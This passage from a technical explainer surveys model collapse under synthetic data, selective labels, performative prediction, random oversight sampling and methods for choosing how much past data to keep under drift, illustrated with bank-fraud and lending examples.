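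The smallest model started with a test loss of 1.82 (lower is better). By the fourth model in the sequence, the loss had risen to 2.39 with replacement and fallen to 1.74 with accumulation. With replacement, the loss reached 2.91 by the tenth model. When the researchers replaced the data but let the artificial dataset grow to match the size of the accumulated one, the fourth model's loss was 2.18, so quantity alone can't explain the benefit of keeping the old stories. Replacement did much worse when the stories were generated at a lower temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely words, and the loss reached 9.85 by the tenth model.

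The theory predicts a slight rise under accumulation, so the fall from 1.82 to 1.74 needs another explanation. A likely one is that models with more data trained for longer, since each model went through its data once. On a fifth of TinyStories, accumulation lowered the loss by 0.28 when models went through the data once but by only 0.12 when they went through it three times. The first model was probably undertrained. Calling the initial data "real" is also odd, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two ways of using later data.

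The results with images were less reassuring. With replacement, a model that generated faces eventually produced only one kind of face. With accumulation, its test error still rose, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses became rare in the generated faces, although the model could still reconstruct glasses when given a photograph that contained them. In a third test, on the shapes of drug molecules, the error stayed roughly constant over eight rounds of accumulation.

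Dey and Donoho extended the theory to a large family of statistical models, including logistic regression. With large samples, the variance of the final estimate is again G times that of the first if new data replace the old, and at most π²/6 times if the data accumulate. With accumulation, the final estimate is therefore at least as precise as one based on 6/π², or about 61%, of the initial data. The learner would still have done better to fit the initial data once and stop.

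Dey and Donoho's proof assumes that the real data come from a distribution the model can represent, that the learner generates only the labels while the inputs come from a known, unchanging source, and that each batch is large enough for the estimator to behave approximately like an average. A language model satisfies none of these assumptions exactly. They also simulated a version that needs less compute, in which each generation trains on n examples drawn at random from all the accumulated data. Its variance seemed to level off above 1.645V over 100 generations, but they could not tell whether it would stay there.

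### Is a vanishing share of real data safe?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They claim that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and that mixing in real data generally doesn't help unless the synthetic share shrinks to nothing. Their basic case is linear regression with d inputs and n training examples, of which a fraction p₂ is synthetic. When n is much larger than d, the test error is approximately

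σ²d/n + p₂²c²

where c² is the average squared difference between the real and synthetic labels for the same input. More data shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged, so the error eventually stops falling.

The size of that second term depends on the share of synthetic data. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1. With 20% synthetic data, the error can't fall below 0.04, and the synthetic data account for half the total error once there are 25 examples per input. With 1%, the floor is 0.0001, and it takes 10,000 examples per input for the synthetic data to account for half. If a scaling law flattens at 0.0001, that is "collapse" in a much weaker sense than when a model writes nonsense.

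The formula is compatible with the π²/6 result. Dohmatob and colleagues hold c² fixed as the data grow, which makes sense if the generator has a lasting flaw. In the accumulation experiment of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, however, the synthetic labels are wrong only because the first model learned from a finite sample. If that sample had T examples, c² is about σ²d/T. With almost entirely synthetic data, the error floor is also about σ²d/T, which is the first model's own error. Both analyses therefore imply that accumulating synthetic data improves little, if at all, on the initial fit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say this avoids collapse because the error stays bounded, while Dohmatob and colleagues would call it collapse because more data no longer help.

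Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Under some definitions, any rise in error is collapse. Under others, error must rise without limit, or the rate at which it falls with more data must change. Others are based on a loss of variety or of rare cases. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

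Schaeffer and colleagues side with accumulation, arguing that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They answer Dohmatob and colleagues by pointing out that the error can remain bounded even as the real share falls to zero. This is correct for unbounded error, but it doesn't refute a claim about scaling laws, which they accept may change. They also aren't neutral referees, since two of them worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*

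Their strongest remaining concern is the loss of rare cases. Suppose the bank's 10,000 initial transactions are a list of categories, and each generation replaces the list with 10,000 random draws from it. The number of cloned-card frauds, initially 30, will fluctuate, and once it reaches zero the category can never return. By a standard calculation for such processes, the chance that the category has disappeared is about half after 85 generations. Total collapse, with only one category left, takes far longer. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected time is proportional to the number of examples multiplied by the entropy of the distribution, a measure of its variety. They estimate that total collapse would take trillions of models for the text on the internet. If the bank keeps its initial list, the 30 frauds remain in the data, although a model may still learn to ignore them.

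Dohmatob and colleagues' own experiments also gave mixed results. Small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits stopped improving when part of their data was synthetic. Synthetic stories slowed the improvement of a 124-million-parameter language model, but its eventual plateau was predicted rather than observed. At a larger scale, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on a mixture of natural and rephrased text didn't harm performance. Textbook-style text generated from scratch often did, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. Rephrasing probably does less damage because it keeps information from a human source, but a single round doesn't show what would happen over repeated rounds.

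### Adding fresh real data

Most real systems continue to receive some genuine data. Suppose that a fraction α of each new batch is real and the rest comes from the latest model, and that the learner keeps everything but can't tell which is which. The earlier derivation then becomes

m_G − μ = (1 − α/G) × (m_(G−1) − μ) + e_G/G

The new factor, 1 − α/G, pulls the estimate back towards the truth. The product of these factors is the weight that the initial sampling error still has. The results below are for 100 equal batches, after which the initial data is 1% of the total.

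| Real fraction of each new batch | Weight left on the initial error | Variance compared with the first fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Share and influence agree only in the last row. With 10% real data, an error in the initial set still has two thirds of its original effect, because the model has copied it into most of the later data. The variance falls below that of the first fit, but it is more than eight times the 0.09V that a learner would get if it could tell the real examples, which add up to 10.9 batches, from the synthetic ones.

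*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for a much wider class of models. Suppose that a model trained only on real data would have an error proportional to t^(−p) after t rounds. For an average, p is 1/2. The paper shows that with contamination, the error shrinks at least as fast as the slower of t^(−α) and t^(−p), apart from a logarithmic factor when the two rates are equal. When α is 0.1, halving this bound takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, so convergence can be too slow to be of much use.

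The theory also covers biased real data. If all the real data share the same bias, the model converges to the biased distribution. If the bias fades over time, the model can recover, but no faster than the bias fades. A bank whose first transactions came only from city branches could therefore correct the bias by collecting less biased data later.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text mixed with its own output. With no real text, its output lost almost all variety and its predictions of held-out text got steadily worse. With 10% real text, it kept most of its variety and its predictions continued to improve. However, each round trained the existing model on a new mixture, while the theorem assumes training on all the data accumulated so far. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the loss that language models usually minimise.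 The experiment is good evidence that a little real data helps, but not that the predicted rate applies.

A learner can forget initial errors much faster by dropping old data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies image-generating models that train in each generation on a fraction α of fresh real data and a fraction 1 − α of data generated by the current model. When the errors are small, the effect of an error on the paper's measure of distance from the real distribution is multiplied by (1 − α)^(2m) after m generations. With 10% fresh data, an error from 10 generations ago has 12% of its original effect. But each generation also makes new errors, and if these don't shrink, the total doesn't either. In the averaging example, training only on the latest batch, with 10% real data, leaves a variance of about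 5.3V, while keeping all the data leaves 0.78V after 100 batches.

Training on a model's own labels can even improve it for a while. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, study linear regression in which the first model learns from noisy real labels. Each later model trains on new inputs labelled by the previous model, with no added noise. The models have more parameters than training examples, so each fit loses part of what the previous model had learned. If there are twice as many parameters as examples, the noise from the initial labels halves in each round. A strong pattern in the data fades more slowly. In one setting, where the pattern lies along a direction with 25 times the variance of the others, it loses only about 4% per round.

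Test error therefore falls at first, then rises once little noise remains and the loss of the pattern matters more. After enough rounds, the model forgets everything it learned from the initial data. Wu and colleagues propose a form of cross-validation to decide when to stop. Their result is consistent with the coefficient of 1 in the averaging example, because an average with enough data has nothing to discard. They note that their procedure leaves the model unchanged when there are at least as many examples as parameters.

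### Labels only for accepted cases

Even when all the labels are real, the learner's decisions can determine which ones it sees. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent if nobody investigates. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It is worse than the problem DAgger solves, because an expert can say how to steer from any position on a track, but nobody can look up whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

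Suppose a lender accepts any group of applicants whose estimated default rate is at most 10%. The initial data include 20 loans to self-employed people, whose true default rate is 8%. The lender should accept them, but there is a 21% chance that at least 3 of the 20 defaulted, which would put the estimate at 15% or more. If that happens, the lender refuses every self-employed applicant and gets no more data about them. Ten years later, the 20 loans may be a negligible share of the data, but the lender still refuses the whole group because of them.

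The lender would correct the opposite mistake. If the true default rate were 12% and the first 20 loans happened to go well, the lender would accept more self-employed people, see some of them default and change its mind. Selective labels therefore let only undue pessimism persist. They also hide drift, because the lender has no way to notice if the refused group's finances improve.

Data from accepted applicants can be misleading even about refused applicants with identical records. Suppose a loan officer interviews applicants whose records are the same and accepts those who make a good impression. If the officer judges well, the accepted applicants will repay more often than the refused ones would have. A model trained on the accepted loans will then underestimate the risk of lending to applicants with that record, because it has no information about the interviews. Importance weights can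 rebalance the mix of records among accepted applicants, but they can't recover what the officer noticed or supply outcomes for a group with no accepted loans.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A deployed model can also change the outcomes themselves. If a lender charges more interest to people it considers risky, the higher payments may cause some of them to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining then means repeatedly collecting data from the deployed model's D(θ), fitting the best model to those data, and deploying the new model.

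A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining leaves such a model unchanged. Suppose that 4% of borrowers default when interest rates ignore risk, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual default rate. A predicted default rate of θ% therefore leads to an actual rate of (4 + 0.5θ)%. A model trained on the initial data predicts 4%, and deploying it raises the actual rate to 6%. Retraining repeatedly on the latest data gives predictions of 6%, 7%, 7.5% and so on, approaching the stable point at 8%.

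If each point of predicted risk instead added 1.2 points, the predictions would go from 4% to 8.8% to 14.6% and keep rising until something outside the equation stopped them. In general, if the response is a + bθ, retraining converges from any starting point when b is between −1 and 1. A negative b describes people who react against the prediction, as fraudsters do when they abandon a method the bank has learned to block. The predictions then alternate between too high and too low.

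Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Let ε be how far the distribution moves per unit change in θ, γ the minimum curvature of the loss, and β a limit on how quickly the gradient of the loss changes with the data or the parameters. If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor each time. For squared error in the lending example, γ/β is 1 and ε is the size of b, so the two conditions match. When ε is γ/β or more, retraining may fail to converge. The proof requires a smooth, strongly convex loss, which deep neural networks generally don't have.

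A model that learns from its own output is the borderline case in which b equals 1. Whatever mean the model generates becomes the mean of its next dataset, so every value is a stable point and the initial data determine where the process starts. If a fraction α of each new dataset is real data, b falls to 1 − α and the true mean becomes the only stable point.

Keeping all past data slows the approach to stability. In the lending example, the fourth model predicts 7.5% if the lender trains only on the latest batch. If the lender trains on all past batches, each the same size, the prediction is still only about 7.55% after 100 batches. The initial data accurately describe lending without risk-based interest rates, but the lender introduced those rates when it deployed its first model.

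A stable outcome can still be bad. At 8%, the lender's predictions are correct and pass any test on current data, but half the defaults result from the lender's own pricing. The lender could discover this only by changing the interest rates for some borrowers and comparing the results.

### Labelling live cases at random

A system can learn about cases that its own decisions would otherwise hide by labelling some of them at random. Paul Christiano's version, described in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, has three steps:

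1. The learner makes a decision about every case.
2. A random process, which the learner can't predict, then selects a small fraction of the cases.
3. A person labels or evaluates the selected cases, and the learner trains on them.

The order matters because any case might be used for training, and the learner must decide before it can know whether a given case will be. The labelled cases are therefore a random sample of those the system faces, so the learner can't behave well on them and badly on the rest, except by chance. A fixed initial dataset offers no such protection, because live cases may differ from it in ways the learner can detect. Christiano considers the full procedure unnecessary for most current systems. He is more interested in whether supervised learning could remain safe with much more capable learners, and argues that changing data and misleading correlations need not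 rule this out.

If the bank's investigators check 300 random transactions and find no mistakes, the bank can be 95% confident that the current error rate is below about 1%. This takes a month if they check 10 of the 1,000 new transactions each day. The sample also has to be current, because checks made before a sudden drift provide no guarantee about the new distribution. Even in a current sample, the labels describe outcomes that the deployed model has influenced. In the lending example, a random check at the stable point would confirm the 8% default rate without revealing that the interest rates had caused half of those defaults.

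For payments, the main cost is investigators' time, which Arbital suggests limiting by labelling only a small fraction of cases. Lending is more expensive because the lender has to approve loans that the model would refuse. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year but approves a random 1% of them. If 20% of those 100 borrowers default and each default costs £5,000, the lender loses £100,000 before counting the interest from the others. In return, it gets data that could lead the model to approve self-employed applicants again. If 500 of the refused applicants are self-employed, the lender gets about five new results a year for them. At that rate, it will need four years to match the 20 loans that caused the problem, so a higher rate of random approval for groups with little data may be worth the cost.

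Random labelling works poorly for rare and grave errors. Suppose the bank's system handles 1,000 transactions a day and makes a disastrous mistake in 1 of every 100,000, or about once every 100 days. If investigators check 1% of transactions, they can expect to find one such mistake every 27 years, after about 100 have occurred. If they check 10%, they still find only about 1 in 10. If a single mistake would be ruinous, even checking every transaction afterwards is too late, and someone has to approve the risky decisions before they take effect.

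The bank's 30 initial examples of cloned cards would be hard to replace for the same reason. If cloned cards still accounted for 0.3% of transactions, checking 10 random transactions a day would uncover one about every 33 days, and collecting another 30 would take nearly three years.

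## Choosing how much of the past to keep

Using older examples lowers a learner's statistical error but usually raises its drift error, so the best cut-off depends on how fast the source is changing.

### The best window under steady drift

A learner that trains only on its r most recent examples has a statistical error of order √(v/r), where v is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the model class. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of the class. It is the size of the largest set of points that the classifiers in the class can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can divide any three points that aren't in a row in every way, but can't do this for any set of four.

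Let D be the most that any classifier's error rate can change between one example and the next. Over r examples, the error rate can change by up to about rD, so

total error ≈ √(v/r) + rD

A longer window shrinks the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window,

r = (v / 4D²)^(1/3)

and a total error of 3(vD/4)^(1/3), or about 1.9 × (vD)^(1/3). Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, credit the cube-root rate to Long (1998). They add that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor if D is all it knows about the drift.

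For the bank, we assume that v = 10, D = 0.000001 and the constants equal 1. At 1,000 transactions a day, this value of D means that a classifier's error rate can change by at most 0.1 percentage points a day.

| Window (examples) | Statistical error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 6,800 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| 13,600 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 27,200 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.046 |
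| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

The best window is about 13,600 examples. The initial data start to leave the window on day 4 and are gone after about 14 days. If the bank kept everything, they would still make up 42% of the total at that point. The formula assumes that the bank collected the initial transactions at 1,000 a day just before launch. If it had collected them over two years, most would be far more outdated than assumed.

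These numbers illustrate how a bound behaves and do not predict the bank's accuracy. The true constants are not 1, and the bound assumes that drift always moves in the most harmful direction at its maximum rate. D is also hard to know. A dataset's equivalent fresh size, the amount of current data that would train an equally good model, is easier to measure. Still, halving or doubling the window in the table raises the total by less than 15%, so its exact size matters little.

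If drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles. If v is eight times as large, both the window and the error double. Flexible models should therefore lose the most accuracy when drift is fast, because they need longer windows.

In *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018) tested this by comparing three related classifiers on synthetic streams of 5,000 examples. Naive Bayes, the simplest, treats the inputs as independent once the class is known. A1DE and A2DE also model how each input depends on one or two others, respectively. The researchers tried windows of 20, 50 and 500 examples, and the table gives each classifier's error rate with its best window.

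| Drift | Naive Bayes | A1DE | A2DE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25.3% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| Slow | 2.9% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The simplest classifier performed best under fast drift and the most flexible one under slow drift, though only by a small margin. Under fast drift, naive Bayes did best with the shortest window, as expected, but A1DE and A2DE surprisingly did better with longer ones. Zaidi and colleagues explain that no window suited these two well. A short window held too little data for their many estimates. A long one mixed too many distributions, but it did give them good estimates of the few probabilities that never changed.

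### Exponential decay

A window drops each example abruptly, while exponential decay gradually reduces its weight. Whenever a new example arrives, the learner multiplies all existing weights by a factor g, slightly below 1, so an example that is n steps old has weight gⁿ. A learner that only keeps counts, like naive Bayes, can do this by multiplying its counts by g, without storing any examples.

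The half-life, the age at which the weight has fallen to one half, is about 0.69/(1 − g) examples. With g = 0.9999, it is 6,931 examples, or about a week at the bank. In a long stream the weights add up to 1/(1 − g) and their squares to 1/(1 − g²), so

effective sample size = (1 − g²) / (1 − g)² = (1 + g) / (1 − g)

which here is 19,999. Theoretical work often describes decay by its total weight, 1/(1 − g), and calls this the effective window. That figure is only half as large, so it is easy to confuse the two.

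A window of 19,999 examples has the same effective sample size as the decay and the same average age, 9,999 examples, so the two produce the same variance and bias if the quantity being averaged drifts at a constant rate. To match the bank's best window of 13,600, g would have to be about 0.99985.

After a sudden change, exponential decay shifts weight to the new source sooner than a sliding window does, but takes longer to remove the old one. Once 5,000 new examples have arrived, decay with g = 0.9999 gives the new source 39% of the weight, while a window of 20,000 examples gives it 25%. After 20,000 new examples, the window contains nothing from the old source, but under decay the old source still has 14% of the weight.

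If there are n₀ initial examples and m new ones, the initial set's share of the total weight is

gᵐ(1 − g^n₀) / (1 − g^(m + n₀))

After 30 days with g = 0.9999, the bank's initial data have about 3% of the weight, compared with 25% if all data were weighted equally. After 90 days, the figures are less than 0.01% and 10%.

Zaidi and colleagues also tried decay. Under fast drift, naive Bayes had an error of 18.6% with decay, compared with 25.3% with the best window. Under medium drift, the window did better, with an error of 5.3% against 6.0%. These differences probably come more from the settings tested than from the methods themselves. The best decay rate under fast drift had an effective sample size of about 13, shorter than any window they tried. Under medium drift, it was about 40, against a window of 50.

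### Finding the window without knowing the drift rate

Someone still has to choose r or g, and the right choice depends on D. If the bank thinks drift is eight times slower than it is, its window will be four times too long and the bound will be 67% above its minimum. If it thinks drift is eight times faster than it is, its window will be a quarter of the right length and the bound will be 42% above its minimum. The drift rate may also change, in which case no fixed choice stays right.

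The bank can't easily measure D, because it sees only one example from each moment's distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm avoids measuring it and asks only whether a longer window would help:

1. The learner starts with a window containing just the latest example, so r = 1.
2. It compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r. For every classifier in the model class, it considers the difference between the error rates on the two sets, and it finds the largest such difference.
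3. If this difference is at most four times the bound on the statistical error of r examples, the learner doubles the window and returns to step 2.
4. If the difference is larger, or if there are fewer than 2r examples, the learner stops and trains on the latest r.

Doubling the window from r to 2r examples reduces the statistical error by a known amount. It increases the drift error by no more than the true difference between the two windows, which the learner can estimate because both contain at least r examples. A large difference also shows that the source has changed substantially within the last 2r examples, so the learner has good reason to stop doubling. ADWIN, a popular drift detector, also compares parts of a window.

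For two-class problems, the learner can carry out step 2 without checking every classifier, of which there may be infinitely many. It flips the labels in the newer half of the latest 2r examples and trains one classifier on the result. Suppose some classifier has an error rate of 2% on the older half and 8% on the newer half. Flipping the newer labels turns the 8% into 92%, so the average over both halves is 47%. The three-point gap below 50% equals the difference between the classifier's original error rates on the latest r examples (8%) and the latest 2r (5%). The classifier with the lowest error on the flipped data therefore has the largest difference. This works if the class contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, and Mazzetto and Upfal give a slower method for other classes.

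They prove that, with high probability, the resulting error is at most a constant times the bound for the best window, apart from a very slowly growing logarithmic term. If the source never changes, the learner keeps more than half of its data. They also show that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The constant can be large, though. If the bank's source drifts steadily at the full rate D, the two sets differ by rD/2. Without sampling noise, and with the other constants set to 1, the algorithm would keep doubling the window until it reached 131,072 examples, almost ten times the best length. The bound at that length is 0.14, compared with 0.041 at the best length. A designer could lower the threshold, but then the proof would no longer apply.

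The adaptive algorithm has a clearer advantage when changes cancel out. Mazzetto and Upfal describe a source that changes by D at every step but alternates between two small regions of the input, so it never moves far from its current state. If D is 0.001, a method that assumes the changes accumulate uses a window of order 100 examples and can guarantee an error of order 0.1. The adaptive algorithm uses nearly all the data, and its error bound approaches order 0.001.

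Step 2 requires finding the best classifier on the flipped data, which is computationally hard for many model classes. An approximate answer will do, but it weakens the guarantee. The theory also assumes independent examples, which a burst of frauds by one gang would violate.

*An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea when there are no true labels, only several imperfect rules that vote on each case. A pair of rules scores +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. If their accuracies are p and q and their mistakes are independent given the true label, their average score is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Rules that are right 90% and 80% of the time average 0.48. With at least three rules that all do better than chance, the learner can estimate each rule's accuracy from these averages. It uses a long window while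 the scores are stable and a shorter one when they change. A bank with several hand-written fraud rules could notice that one was losing accuracy before any customer had reported a fraud, provided the rules' mistakes are independent in this way.

Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare trained models. Data arrive in periods, such as days, and at the start of each period the learner chooses a window as follows:

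1. It fits one model to the latest period, another to the latest two, another to the latest four, and so on.
2. It takes each model and compares it with every model from a shorter window, using the data in that shorter window.
3. It rejects the longer window if its model does worse in any of these comparisons by more than a threshold.
4. It uses the model from the longest window that it hasn't rejected, and deletes all data from before that window.

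Huang and Wang call the procedure "expansion until proven guilty". The threshold is roughly the gap that chance alone could produce, so it shrinks as the shorter window grows.

Huang and Wang's test ignores changes that don't affect the choice of model. Suppose the rule "block every payment under £5" becomes much less accurate, while the best classifier stays the same. Mazzetto and Upfal's test may shorten the window, because it checks whether the error rate of any classifier in the class has changed. Huang and Wang's test keeps the older data, which are still useful for finding the best classifier.

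They tested the method by predicting daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, from the weather with linear regression. It did about as well as a 30-day window, the best of the seven fixed windows they tried. They also used the method to decide how many nurses to schedule, based on weekly emergency visits in New York, and its costs were between 3% and 64% lower than those of the fixed windows. The 3% is the gain over the best fixed window, which a hospital could have identified only afterwards.

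The method needs no estimate of the drift rate, but it does need a constant for the thresholds. Huang and Wang used 10 for electricity and 5 for nurses, and they acknowledge that the thresholds depend on knowledge of the noise and the model class. A hospital would therefore still have to tune the constant, although it would perhaps change less than the drift rate.

### A decay rate for each example

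All these methods treat examples of the same age alike. This is a poor fit for the bank because its initial genuine payments may stay relevant longer than its initial frauds. A 14-day window would also delete the 30 cloned-card frauds, even if criminals were still cloning cards.

Jain and Shenoy (2024), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, learn how quickly each training example's weight should decay with age. They start with 16 decay curves, from very fast to very slow, and a small neural network, the scorer, sets the mix of curves for each example. They train the main model on the weighted examples, measure its loss on newer examples, adjust the scorer to reduce that loss, and repeat. The scorer therefore learns to give a high weight to old examples that help reduce the model's loss on newer ones.

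They tested the method on 39 million photos taken between 2004 and 2014. The task was to identify which of 712 regions a photo came from. The training photos covered about 54 months, the newer set covered the next 6 months, and the test photos covered the 5 years after that. In the first test year, their model was right 49.1% of the time, compared with 45.9% for a model trained with equal weights. By the fifth year, their model was right 47.2% of the time and the equal-we
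ights model 41.0%. The fairer comparison is with other methods that also used the newer set to guide training, since it gave them the same information about the future. The best of these reached 43.3% in the fifth year.

When they tested simpler variants, one decay rate for all examples beat equal weights, a mixture of rates beat a single rate, and a separate mixture for each example did best. On average, the learned weights fell more slowly with age than the best single exponential curve, and photos from the same period received very different weights. With a single rate, discounting useless old photos quickly enough probably means discounting useful ones too quickly.

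Training took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long per pass through the data. The method also has to store old examples, so a learner that discards each one after use can't apply it. And the bank couldn't count on it to protect the cloned-card fraud examples, because the scorer may give them little weight unless the newer set happens to include similar ones.

### Dynamic regret and restarts

Theorists compare forgetting strategies over a whole stream by their regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model, chosen in hindsight, on the same examples. Regret is a lenient standard when the source changes. Suppose the fraud rate is 1% for the first half of a year and 3% for the second. Under squared error, the best single estimate is 2%, so a learner that always predicts 2% has no regret, although it is off by one percentage point every day.

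Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best model for each moment. By this measure, the learner that always predicts 2% accumulates one squared percentage point of regret a day. Dynamic regret can't be small if the source changes arbitrarily, so results depend on how much it changes.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, describe drift with a variation budget V, an upper limit on the total change in the loss function over T steps. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the dynamic regret of every method, and the gap between the learner's average performance and the benchmark never shrinks to zero. If V grows more slowly, a learner can close that gap over time by restarting. It runs a standard algorithm with low ordinary regret for a fixed number of steps, then discards everything and starts again.

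A rough calculation shows how often to restart. Over m steps, a standard algorithm typically has regret of order √m, so T/m separate runs add up to T/√m. Change within the runs adds at most about mV. The sum is smallest when

m = (T / 2V)^(2/3)

and is then about 1.9 × T^(2/3)V^(1/3). For the bank, a D of 0.000001 adds up to V = 1 over a million transactions, which gives a restart every 6,300 transactions, or roughly every six days after launch. The average regret per step is proportional to (V/T)^(1/3), and V/T is the drift per example, so this is the same cube-root law as for windows.

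Restarts are easy to carry out, but the learner must know V in advance and has no data right after a restart. Under steady drift, a window makes better use of recent examples. Restarting still performs within a constant factor of the best possible method in this setting if the budget is right.

The budget is also crude, since it counts harmless changes. Huang and Wang divide the stream into segments within which the best model moves by less than the statistical error of an estimate from that segment. They show that their method's dynamic regret is roughly proportional to the number of segments, if the loss has a single well-defined minimum. Streams with the same total variation can have very different numbers of segments. For example, a best model that moves by 0.001 at each of a million steps has a total variation of 1,000. The stream has one segment if the model flips back and forth between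 two values, but about 10,000 if it keeps moving in one direction for 100 steps at a time.

When V is unknown, a learner can run several restart schedules at once. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (2026) does this for a seller who sets a price and sees only the revenue from that price. Copies of the algorithm restart every 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps, and the method shifts weight towards the schedules that perform well. For a million steps, 15 copies are enough. The seller thus learns how often to discard old data, but the bound on dynamic regret grows as T^(7/9) instead of T^(2/3), mainly because a single revenue figure gives so little information.

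### Combining learners with different memories

A combination that shifts weight between models can have a long memory even if each model has a short one. Suppose the bank combines two fraud models, called experts, and halves an expert's weight after each mistake. If one expert makes 100 more mistakes than the other before the source changes, its weight falls to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the other's. It must then make 100 fewer mistakes than the other to regain equal weight, however accurate it has become.

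*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) introduced a method called fixed share, which keeps an expert's weight from falling too low to recover quickly. In a simple version, each expert gives up a small fraction of its weight at every step, say 1%, and the total is divided equally among all the experts. With two experts, neither can then have less than 0.5% of the total weight. An expert at that minimum overtakes the other after about 8 cases in which it is right and the other is wrong. The drawback is that the worse expert always gets a little weight.

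The usual analysis of fixed share requires a single standard for judging all the experts, so it does not cover the natural idea of combining learners with different decay factors. Each of these learners is designed to minimise its own discounted regret, in which a loss from a steps ago counts gᵃ times as much as the latest one. If the decay factor g is known, a learner can keep discounted regret to order 1/√(1 − g) by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model a little in the direction that reduces the latest loss.

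Yang, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Discounted Online Convex Optimization*, showed how to do almost as well without knowing the decay factor g. Over T steps, they run learners with decay factors of 1 − 1/T, 1 − 2/T, 1 − 4/T and so on. For a million steps and a total weight of at least 1,000, this takes 11 learners. They combine the first two, then combine the result with the third, and continue until all are included, using a rule that also discounts the past. Their bound holds for all decay factors in the chosen range. It is about √(log T) times the bound for a known g, or less than 4 times for a million steps if the other constants are equal.

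A newer paper, *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (Yang, Yang and Zhang, 2026), makes this special combining rule unnecessary. It starts from the fact that exponential decay is a mixture of windows. In a long stream, the window covering the latest k examples has weight (1 − g)gᵏ⁻¹ in the mixture. The weights of all the windows that include an example a steps old add up to gᵃ, which is that example's weight under exponential decay. Against any fixed model, discounted regret is therefore a weighted average of the regrets over all windows that end now.

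Existing "strongly adaptive" algorithms guarantee low regret on every interval of a stream, so they also have low discounted regret for every g between 0 and 1. One of them matches the 2025 bound using a number of experts that grows only logarithmically. For losses with enough curvature, such as squared error under suitable limits on the data, the bound depends on the logarithm of 1/(1 − g) instead of its square root, a large improvement when g is close to 1.

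These guarantees ensure that the learner has done nearly as well on discounted past losses as any fixed model could have, for every discount rate at once. But they don't show which rate will best suit future data. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction with Applications to Curved Losses* (2026) partly closes this gap by converting bounds on discounted regret into bounds on dynamic regret. For curved losses, however, it notes that the learning rate can be hard to tune even when the amount of drift is known.

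### When old conditions return

Forgetting is a poor strategy if the old source comes back. Suppose the bank faces two fraud patterns, A and B, that alternate every 10,000 transactions and require different labels for the same payments. A single model trained on everything has to compromise between them. A learner with a short window adapts to each pattern but has to learn A from scratch every time it returns. With v = 10 and constants set to 1, this learner's average statistical error over each 10,000-transaction stretch is about 0.063.

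A learner that stores a separate model for each pattern can resume training that model when the pattern returns. When A appears for the tenth time, the learner's model of A has already trained on 90,000 transactions. Once the learner recognises that A is back, its statistical error starts at about 0.0105 and falls to 0.01, which is about a sixth of the other learner's average.

Recognition takes data too, but choosing among M stored models takes less than training a new one. The statistical error of the choice is of order √(ln M / r), with ln M in place of v. For an error of 0.05, the bank needs about 920 transactions to choose among 10 stored models and 4,000 to train a new model with v = 10. If v is 1,000, training takes 400,000, far more than a single turn provides. Storing models therefore helps most when the models are flexible and the old conditions return only briefly.

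A learner doesn't need separate models when the source alternates between patterns that differ only slightly. In Mazzetto and Upfal's example, the learner does best by training one model on all the data, because the source never moves far enough to make the old examples harmful. Separate models become worthwhile when the patterns differ by more than the statistical error of a model trained on one of them.

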